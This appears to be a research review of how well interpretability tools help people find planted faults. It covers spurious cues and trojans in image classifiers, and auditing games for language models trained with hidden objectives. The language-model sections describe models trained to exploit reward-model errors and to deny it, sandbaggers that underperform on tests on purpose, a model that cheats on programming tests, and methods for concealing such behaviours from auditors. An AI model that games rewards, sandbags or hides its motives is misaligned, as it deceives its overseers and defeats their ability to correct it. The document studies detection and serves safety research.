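Only the warning about limitations had a reliable effect on calibration, and only in the ratings of individual cases. People's calibration did not improve steadily over the 15 cases. The set of cases a person saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did, so researchers who use a single set could easily mistake a quirk of those cases for an effect of the explanation.

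Participants rated their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy separately, but they found the three hard to tell apart. Since nobody judged the cases without saliency maps, the experiment does not show whether the maps helped. It also recorded only ratings, and participants did not have to decide whether to see a doctor.

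## Finding faults planted in classifiers

The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment judged one patient at a time, using a model that somebody else had chosen. An engineer inspecting a model must instead decide whether it has a fault serious enough to stop its release. Explanations might help her, but it is hard to test whether they do. If she studies heat maps from an X-ray classifier and concludes that it relies on the brand of scanner, nobody can tell whether she is right without a full list of the classifier's defects.

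Researchers plant a fault in a classifier so they know what people should find. They alter the training data to make an irrelevant cue correlate with one label, train a classifier on the altered data, and check that it has learned to use the cue. They can then count how many people find the fault. If they also show people a sound classifier, they can count false alarms.

### Huskies and snow

The best-known planted fault comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, which they picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

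The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier was wrong about two of them, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

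The explanations may not have caused all of this effect. No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and a second look might have been enough for some students to notice the snow. Colin and colleagues later used separate groups and a placebo in their own husky task, and heat maps still helped people predict the classifier's answers. The explanations therefore probably caused part of the effect.

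The fall in trust is harder to interpret, because nobody judged a sound classifier. Students might have lost trust in any classifier after seeing a few odd explanations. The fault was also easy to guess. Nearly half of the students mentioned snow, among other possibilities, before they saw any explanation, so for them LIME only had to confirm a guess.

### Which faults show up in a heat map

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sorted faults by whether they arise in the training data, in the model itself or in the inputs it receives after training. They planted examples of each and compared the heat maps from a range of attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients.

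| Place of the fault | What the researchers planted | What the heat maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | All birds on a sky background, all dogs in a bamboo forest | Most methods marked the background |
| Training data | Wrong labels on 10% of the images | The maps looked much the same as with correct labels |
| Model | Random numbers in place of some learned weights | Guided Backpropagation and similar methods barely changed |
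| Later inputs | Images of a kind the model was not trained on | The maps often looked like those from a suitable model |

The network trained on birds and dogs had learned the backgrounds, since it was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals.

The evidence that heat maps reveal this fault is good but less uniform than Adebayo and colleagues suggest. They scored each map's similarity to an ideal map on a scale where 1 means identical. When the ideal map marked the whole background and nothing else, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal map. That map, however, was partly made from the method's own map of the background without the animal, so a method could score well just by being consistent.

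Heat maps fail to reveal wrong labels because they show where in the picture the evidence lies, and a dog mislabelled as a bird is still in the same place. A method that ranks training images by their influence on the model looked more promising for this fault. In a small trial with 50 mislabelled images, an engineer working down the ranking would have had to check 11% of the training set, on average, to find a given mislabelled image, compared with about half in random order.

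### Did people use the heat maps?

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, the predicted breeds and heat maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether each classifier was ready for sale. They rated a sound classifier, one with a randomised final layer, one trained on random labels, one tested on breeds absent from its training data, and one that had learned to recognise each breed by the background of the photograph.

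People firmly rejected the first three faulty classifiers, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which a tester who knows dogs can see without a heat map. The classifier that relied on backgrounds is a better test of the maps. Its test images showed dogs in front of the backgrounds it had learned, so its predictions should have revealed little about the fault. The table shows the average ratings.

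| Heat map | Sound classifier | Classifier that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the attributions and relied mainly on the predicted labels. For this one fault, that conclusion seems too strong for two of the methods, plain gradients and SmoothGrad. With these, people rated the faulty classifier at least 1.5 points lower than the sound one, and most said that the maps did not highlight what they expected. With Integrated Gradients, people rated the faulty classifier no lower than the sound one.

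Even the favourable results are uncertain, because the study had no comparison group that saw only photographs and predictions, without heat maps. It is therefore unclear how many people would have become suspicious anyway when every beagle stood in front of a canyon. Some people still recommended the faulty classifier after seeing the maps, which would be a serious problem if a single tester were responsible for approving it.

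### Faults that nobody suspects

In these experiments, the cue was visible in all or nearly all of the pictures. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) considers a harder case, in which an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its images.

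If she suspected the tag, her task would be simple. She would take an X-ray with the tag, ask for an explanation of the answer that the tag goes with, and see whether the tag lit up. If she doesn't suspect it, she has to come across a tagged X-ray by chance and then realise that the highlighted tag matters. Suppose one X-ray in 200 has the tag and she examines 20 heat maps. The chance that even one of them is of a tagged X-ray is

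$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{200}\right)^{20}\approx 9.5\%$$

The other maps cannot mark a tag, because their X-rays don't contain one. They could help only if the network's reliance on tags changed its maps of ordinary X-rays in a way she would notice.

Adebayo and colleagues planted three cues in classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dogs. The cues were a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They measured how much a classifier f relied on a cue by adding it to images that the classifier did not already put in the associated class, j:

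$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(f(x\text{ with the cue})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big)$$

They called a classifier faulty if the score was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. They then compared heat maps from faulty and sound classifiers, again on a scale where 1 means identical. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
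|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty classifier on a tagged image, and the tag's true position | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and sound classifiers on a tagged image | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Faulty and sound classifiers on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that researchers can use the maps to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue. The maps did not reliably help them confirm the blurred background, even when they knew to look for it.

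The second row shows that these methods can raise false alarms. For a tagged image, the maps from a sound classifier and a faulty one looked moderately similar, because the methods tend to highlight the tag whether or not the classifier uses it. An engineer who sees a highlighted tag should therefore remove it from the image and check whether the classifier's answer changes.

For three of the four methods, the third row does not clearly support Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that the maps give no warning when the cue is absent. By the paper's own rule of thumb, a similarity between 0.2 and 0.4 is weak, so the maps of the two classifiers did differ. The paper does not compare two sound classifiers trained separately, which would be needed to tell whether the fault caused the difference. In any case, the engineer has no second classifier for comparison.

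TCAV measures how sensitive a classifier's answer is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It detected the hospital tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms. But a user has to think of testing for a tag, and the scores for ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, gave no sign that anything was wrong.

### Warned and unwarned users

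To see how people would interpret the explanations, Adebayo and colleagues gave classifiers of dog breeds to 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Some received an explicit warning about possible spurious cues. The participants again rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier, and the table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
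|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were both warned and shown TCAV gave the faulty classifier a median rating below the midpoint. This supports the conclusion that none of the methods leads an unwarned person to reject a faulty model. But even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the sound classifier a 4 and the faulty one a 3, while people without explanations gave both a 4. The influential training images lowered the ratings of both classifiers without helping people see which one was faulty.

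Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that explanations contain more information about unsuspected faults than people can see. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on images of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single explanation whether it came from a faulty network, and tested it on explanations from networks it had not encountered.

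On one set of shapes, this classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80 to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. With heat maps, it was right at least 84% of the time on images that lacked the cue but belonged to the class associated with it. A faulty network's heat maps therefore contain traces of the fault even for images without the cue.

An engineer could not easily use those traces. The classifier had learned from many explanations labelled "faulty" or "sound", and all the faulty ones had the same fault. An engineer would not have such a collection for a fault that no one suspected. Cardozo and colleagues say that people often cannot perceive the information, and they suggest developing new techniques to extract it.

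Engineers can also look for a cue that is absent from the picture by examining the training images that influenced the prediction. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to use a red patch to tell sheep from cows, and then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. GradCAM could not reveal the reason because the patch was not in that photograph, but a map of the most influential training image showed the patch. This is only an illustration, and an engineer would still have to realise that the patch was a general problem.

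### Trojans

A network can also have a fault whose trigger is absent from the engineer's data. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested tools on such faults by planting 12 trojans, which are associations between a trigger and a wrong answer. They planted them in a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, by continuing its training on data with a tiny share of altered or relabelled images.

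There were four trojans of each of three types:

- **Patches.** A small picture pasted anywhere in the photograph sets off the wrong answer. A smiley face, for example, makes the network answer "bullfrog" 96% of the time.
- **Styles.** The whole photograph takes on a texture, such as jaguar fur or wood grain.
- **Natural features.** An ordinary object in the scene is the trigger. A photograph with a fork in it becomes a "cicada" 31% of the time.

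Half of the patch and style trojans each worked on photographs of only one class. For example, a strawberry made the classifier label a red wolf as a goose, but it was not meant to change the labels of other animals.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution tools on photographs that already contained a trigger patch, which gave the tools an unrealistic advantage. They measured how closely each heat map matched the patch's position, and compared the tools with an edge detector, which ignores the network. Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Five other tools, including plain gradients and LIME, did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

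The score was computed automatically, so it does not measure what people would have noticed. Someone might recognise a smiley face in a noisy map that poorly matches the face's position. Still, a tool that does no better than an edge detector when the trigger is visible in the image is unlikely to help people much in finding one.

**Feature synthesis.** These tools adjust an artificial picture until the network gives a chosen answer, such as "cicada", and need no photographs of the trigger. If the network associates forks with cicadas, fork-like shapes may appear in the picture. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two new ones. One new method trains an image generator to produce many such pictures, and the other searches a collection of real photographs for ones with a similar effect on the network.

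They showed the results to 1,000 people, with a separate group of 100 for each method and another for all nine methods together. People saw ten pictures for each trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. With the best method they were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. In terms of normalised gain, that is

$$\frac{0.49-0.125}{1-0.125}\approx 0.42$$

Some methods showed no convincing sign of success, and none reliably helped with style trojans. Pictures made for individual internal neurons were less useful than pictures made for the network's final answer. Combining all nine methods gave the best overall result, but the difference was not statistically significant.

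Choosing a trigger from a list is much easier than naming it unaided. The researchers also made the tools' task easier by specifying which wrong answer to look for. An engineer with a suspect ImageNet network would have to investigate 1,000 classes without knowing whether any of them had a trojan.

### The 2024 competition

A competition the following year had four new trojans and no list of options to choose from. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) told entrants the wrong answer that each trojan produced and asked them to work out the trigger by any means. All four triggers were everyday objects. The table shows the guesses, with the correct ones in bold.

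| Method | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *True trigger* | *Spoon* | *Carrot* | *Chair* | *Potted plant* |
| SNAFUE | **Spoon** | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | **Spoon** | **Carrot** | **Chair** | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | **Spoon** | Basket | **Chair** | **Potted plant** |
| TextCAVs | **Spoon** | **Carrot** | **Chair** | **Potted plant** |
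| RFLA-Gen2 | **Wooden spoon** | **Carrot** | **Chair** | **Flowerpot** |

In some of the wrong guesses, the tool had probably found something the network legitimately associates with the class. A barrel looks like a drum, for example, and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. The developers of Prototype Generation describe the same difficulty, that pictures made for a class tend to show its ordinary features, which can hide a rarer trigger.

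The two methods that found all four triggers avoided this problem by comparing the network with a version that had no trojans. TextCAVs, for example, ranks words by how much more sensitive the altered network is to them than the clean one is. This is sensible when someone suspects that a known model has been tampered with, but less useful for a fault that arose in ordinary training, because there is no clean version.

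RFLA-Gen2 also set a record for helping the public identify the original 12 trojans. Across the 2023 study and the competition, researchers found methods that helped people recognise all the patch and natural-feature trojans, but style trojans remained hard to identify.

### Newer tests and the current position

More recent work uses automated investigators. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 image recognition systems with 18 types of planted reliance on visual attributes. One bird detector, for example, responds more strongly to birds on a beach. A language-model agent proposes what a system relies on, generates or edits images to test this, and measures the system's responses. It then predicts which new images will get high and low scores. If the predictions fail, it revises its explanation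 and tries again, usually stopping after two to four rounds.

The agent did better when it checked its conclusions this way than when it stopped at its first answer. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so a current agent would probably do better. Its method needs no heat maps or access to activations, and is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which is testing the model directly.

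The benchmark is less suitable for tools that read activations. Li and colleagues created each fault by joining two programs, one that detects the object and one that lowers the score if the chosen attribute is missing. No network learned the faulty association, so these tools would not find it in the form that training produces.

Other new methods have still not been tested for whether they help people find faults. *DEXTER* (2025), which generates pictures and text to explain a classifier, includes a study in which 100 people judged how well the explanations matched what the classifier attended to, but they did not have to find a planted fault.

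Several tools can confirm that a classifier relies on a visible cue that someone already suspects. Specialists can also find an unknown object that triggers a given wrong answer, at least when they have a clean version of the network. So far, no comparable evidence shows that an ordinary user with an explanation will notice a fault that nobody has mentioned. Most of the tools have also failed to reveal faults that affect the whole picture, such as blur and style.

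### Easier or stranger than natural faults

These results apply to real debugging only as far as planted faults resemble natural ones, and planted faults may be easier to find. Casper and colleagues point out that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, and the cues that Ribeiro and Adebayo each planted matched the label every time or nearly so. A natural cue may predict the label only slightly better than chance and overlap with several other cues. There is little reason to expect a tool that misses strong, simple faults to find these.

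Planted faults can also be stranger than natural ones, which makes them harder to guess. Nothing about cicadas suggests forks, but a radiologist might well suspect that a pneumonia detector uses hospital-specific markers, one of the real cases mentioned in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026). A tool that fails to reveal the fork trojan might still be useful to an expert with good guesses about what is wrong, so a poor score on trojans is not conclusive. Casper and colleagues are similarly cautious about what failure on their benchmark means.

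Researchers also plant faults that they can describe in a word or two, but a classifier trained on natural data may have flaws that are harder to describe. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding spurious concepts in a classifier without specifying them in advance. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the method found concepts that matched the known cue. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the concepts only partly matched the gender label that researchers usually treat as the source of bias. The method may have missed some of the bias or found something real that the label does not capture, and researchers cannot tell which from the label alone.

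Testing explanations on a wider range of planted faults would help. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models, but warns that results from such tests might not transfer to real use.

### From finding a fault to repairing it

For some models, a fault is easy to remove once an engineer has found it. Ribeiro and colleagues used a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism partly by names and message headers. It was 94% accurate on posts from the same collection but only 57% accurate on websites about the same subjects. Online workers with no training in machine learning used LIME's explanations to mark words for the classifier to ignore. After three rounds of deletion and retraining, which took just under 11 minutes in total, the classifier did much better on the websites.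 The study had no comparison group that chose words without explanations, so it is unclear how much LIME helped.

Spurious cues are harder to remove from an image classifier than from a text classifier, because a cue such as snow is not a single input that an engineer can delete like a word. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of repairing image classifiers when data are scarce and the spurious cue is very strong. Four of them require labels showing which images contain the cue. People rarely have time to label thousands of images, so they also tried SpRAy, which groups similar heat maps to reveal the different ways a classifier makes its predictions. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the spurious pattern.

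The repair methods that use explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which does not need labels for the cue. It creates altered images that flip the classifier's answer, gets a teacher's feedback on them, and adds the corrected examples to the training data. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) also reports that it beat the alternatives on five datasets. But Bender helped to develop the method, so a comparison by an unconnected team would be more convincing.

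Vitry and colleagues repair a classifier without retraining it, by suppressing the suspicious concepts whenever it runs. Accuracy on the group of images where the classifier did worst, such as birds on the unexpected background, rose by up to 17.9 percentage points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA.

Checking a repair requires examples that break the spurious pattern, such as huskies in snow. Delzer and Bender found that when the validation data contained very few of these, researchers could not reliably choose between repair methods or tune their settings. An engineer who knows what is wrong with a classifier may therefore still need to collect new photographs to tell whether she has fixed it.

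## Finding behaviours hidden in language models

A language model's fault may appear only on one topic or with one kind of user, and the model may answer falsely when asked about it directly. Researchers run auditing games to test which tools help with such faults. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and usually also trains it not to mention that behaviour when asked. Auditors who do not know what the behaviour is then investigate the model. As with the trojans in image classifiers, the organisers planted the behaviour, so they know the right answer.

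### Four teams and a model that sought high scores

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams of researchers examined a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. During training, chatbots like this one get scores from a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judgement. The organisers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They taught Claude that reward models make these errors and trained it to exploit 47 of them.

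The model then also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. These behaviours have only one thing in common, which is that they supposedly earn high scores, so the organisers concluded that the model had a general tendency to seek high scores. They also trained it not to give this as the reason for its behaviour when asked.

Three of the four teams received a sample of the training data along with the model, and the fourth did not. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. The three teams with data gave the right cause and the full list of behaviours, and the team without data failed. These three teams had all found the small part of the data that described reward models' errors. They could then read the list there or ask the model what it knew about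 those errors.

In the best team, one researcher found these documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which features became active, and found one that was also active on the documents about reward models. The organisers later put the same sentence into a semantic search, a much simpler tool that ranks documents by how close they are in meaning. It found the documents equally well without using the audited model, so finding them did not require extracting hidden knowledge from the model.

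The autoencoder was more useful for explaining a particular answer. Searching the data for an omelette recipe with chocolate in it returns only other recipes, but some of the features active while the model writes that recipe are about reward models' errors. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This intervention is better evidence than a list of active features.

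The game's results can't be used to rank the tools, because only four teams played and they chose their own methods. Anthropic also warns that a real model's data may not contain a small set of documents that explains its fault.

### Replacing the human auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In 2025, Anthropic gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and it often fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

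If each attempt independently has a 13% chance of success, at least one of four attempts will succeed 43% of the time. Part of the remaining difficulty was therefore probably recognising the right answer among the wrong ones. The researchers report that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. They had also used this game to develop the agent, so its success rates may not hold for other games.

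Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used the same game, but without access to the training data. An agent that could read a natural-language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts. Without those descriptions, it succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The descriptions clearly helped, although the agent still failed in most attempts and the test covered only one model.

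### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, *AuditBench*, to compare tools on many models at once. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version always flatters the user, one is sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

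The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it or with documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to reveal its behaviour, using a weaker or a stronger method, for a total of 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents described their own behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after the stronger method.

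The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations and had one further tool in 12 of them. Black-box tools changed how it prompted the target, while white-box tools read or altered the target's activations. In each configuration, the agent made 16 attempts on each model, for a total of 896. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

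| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with generated prompts | **58.0%** |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a given start of an answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
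| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools had the target model produce something other than an ordinary reply. They did better than plain chat only when another language model generated a large and varied set of prompts for them. Zhong and colleagues had criticised earlier games because auditors can often extract hidden information from a model just by asking enough questions, which makes it hard to isolate what interpretability tools contribute.

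The best tool's 58.0% success rate is an average across four equal-sized groups of models, and its results differed widely by training method. It succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on document-trained models with weaker concealment and 82.6% on those with stronger concealment, so its success rate on conversation-trained models must have averaged only about 31%. The tool prompts the target model to continue a text, which is close to what the document-trained models did in training.

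White-box tools also helped only in some groups. On document-trained models with weaker concealment, the easiest group, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. On conversation-trained models with weaker concealment, it was about 34% with or without a white-box tool. With stronger concealment, white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones. Over all four groups, white-box tools made almost no difference on average.

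Honesty steering lowered this average. It scored 11 points below chat alone in the easiest group, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51% there. The best of those four were activation oracles and another form of steering, which each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little in any group.

Sparse autoencoders did help in some cases. In the easiest group, the agent found one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance and criticism of government. But on the same model, the agent succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with each of two black-box tools.

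Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. The benchmark therefore measures how often the agent's shortlist includes the right answer, but not how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a model with no planted behaviour.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models in a game where human teams tried to identify sandbaggers, models that do worse on a test than they could. The organisers supplied two models that underperformed on certain tests and, as decoys, three harmless models with odd habits. At first the auditors classified only one of the five correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. After they were allowed to train the models themselves, they classified two correctly.

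Probes, simple classifiers that read activations, correctly signalled deception in one of the sandbagging models. They also raised false alarms about the harmless decoys, so the auditors did not know when to trust them. The game had too few models and only one team of auditors, so it can't be used to estimate a reliable error rate, but the auditors' results would have looked much better without the decoys.

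### From evidence to the right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They applied each tool to each model and had another language model judge whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

Agents often leave a tool unused or use it badly. When the agent could make the target continue plain text but had to write the prompts itself, it did not use the tool at all in two thirds of attempts. In this setup, it succeeded in only about 15% of attempts on document-trained models whose behaviours were reliably revealed by the version with generated prompts. When the agent could choose how the target's answer began, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway.

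A tool can also distract the agent from methods that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as a wish for self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. They found some behaviours that Petri had revealed but missed others that chat alone would normally have found. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

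Even when relevant evidence appears, the agent has to interpret it correctly. One model was trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The agent made similar mistakes with black-box evidence. It had explicit descriptions in Petri's summaries of another model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but took this for flattery.

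A stronger agent might avoid some of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. For now, showing that a tool's output contains a useful hint is not enough to show that an auditor using the tool would find the fault.

One way around the third problem is to use a tool that outputs a hypothesis directly. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. They trained it on hundreds of models with known behaviours, then attached it to models not used in training. On AuditBench, an agent with this add-on succeeded in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. These comparison figures come from an earlier version of the benchmark results, so the 59% should not be compared with the 58.0% above.

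Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on a copy of the model that sought high scores. With the add-on, the model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two without it. Its reports never mentioned that it was trying to get high scores, which the original teams had to find.

### Traces of narrow training

Most of these models learned their behaviour in a short extra round of training on a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that such training can make a model unusually easy to read. They gave 10,000 ordinary texts to a model from before the extra training and to the same model afterwards. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two sets of activations:

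$$\bar{\delta}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h_j^{\text{after}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{before}}(x_i)\Big)$$

Here x_i is one of the N texts and h_j is the activation at position j. Changes that depend on the text tend to cancel out in the average, leaving a constant shift that the training added to the activations for every text, including texts unrelated to the planted behaviour.

The researchers translated this shift into words and added it to the model's activations to see how its answers changed. When they added the shift to a model that had acquired a preference for cats, its joke about a barista and a quantum physicist began with a "cozy cat coffee".

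An agent running on GPT-5 used these results to investigate 33 models. With five questions to each model, it identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent without access to the activations did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent also gave a fairly detailed description of the training for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cake, the model can predict all of them a little better by always giving words about cake a higher probability. To check this, they replaced the shift with the corresponding part of the original model's activations. The trained models got worse at predicting their training texts, as expected, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

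Mixing ordinary text into the training data greatly reduced the traces. Even one ordinary text for every ten about the planted subject reduced them substantially, though one model also learned the planted facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared, just as the best methods for finding trojans needed a clean classifier.

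These findings may explain part of the AuditBench results. White-box tools helped most with models trained on 40,000 documents about a single behaviour. The tools did not help with the conversation-trained models, whose training data contained as many ordinary conversations as demonstrations of the behaviour.

### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

Models with stronger behaviours may be easier to audit. To separate this effect from that of the training method, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained models with the same behaviour to show it about equally often. A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour. They trained 61 models of about a billion parameters each, using seven training methods and two base models. Each model had one of three harmless behaviours: treating false facts about baking as true, favouring Italian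 food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations.

An investigator using an activation oracle named the habit correctly 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was only 10.8% for models that acquired the habit as part of a broader stage of their original training, which is closer to how a behaviour might arise naturally. The researchers also trained new models to imitate the first models' answers. These imitators showed their habits about as often, but the investigator named the habit correctly only 16.3% of the time. This may be because the imitators were trained on the first models' ordinary-looking answers, not on the stilted text written to plant the habit.

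No simple rule predicted which models would be easy to read. The ranking of the training methods varied between habits and sometimes between base models. Changing only the source of the training data also affected how easy a model was to read. Shuffling the order of the data had little effect for the one habit where the researchers tried it, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the large gaps between models.

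Mixing in unrelated data hid the habit less reliably than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the habit substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and about as hard as before in four. A benchmark developer therefore cannot make a test realistic just by diluting the data.

**Damaged models.** Planting a behaviour can also damage the model and so make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method that kept the same hidden rules. The original versions had lost much of their ability to converse and reason normally, and retraining restored a good part of it. The more general ability a model recovered, the more accurately an investigator could work out its rule with the logit lens.

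Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues. The logit lens tended to reveal a model's habit more clearly when the model scored higher on a general-knowledge test (a correlation of 0.76). Something else about the training could explain these correlations. Still, the logit lens's poor results in Pando may be partly due to the models and not only to the tool.

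An audit can also fail because the model barely shows the hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only 7 passed. The main AuditBench results come from the larger Llama models, which all showed their behaviours more than the original Llama did. Anyone who tests a tool on the smaller models should first check that they show their behaviours.

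### Behaviours that nobody planted

A natural behaviour usually develops during broad training on many subjects. There may be no narrow trace to read, no small set of documents that explains it, and no earlier version of the model that lacks it. Activation-reading tools that rely on any of these will probably do worse on natural behaviours than in most auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues found that such tools did not help with behaviours from real conversations, but their task was to predict the effects of edits, not to discover a hidden behaviour.

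Shenoy and colleagues came closer to the natural case by reversing the order of training. Normally, their add-on learns from a standard model and then describes behaviours added later. For two AuditBench behaviours, they put the behaviour into the model first and trained the add-on afterwards, which made the behaviour part of the add-on's baseline. The share of answers that reported it fell from 22–26% to 8–10%, so most of the add-on's ability to report the behaviour depended on it being a recent change.

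Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that their organisers trained models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that developed the same behaviour by itself might plan it in its written reasoning, where an auditor could read it. Many natural faults will also occur in models that have not been trained to conceal them.

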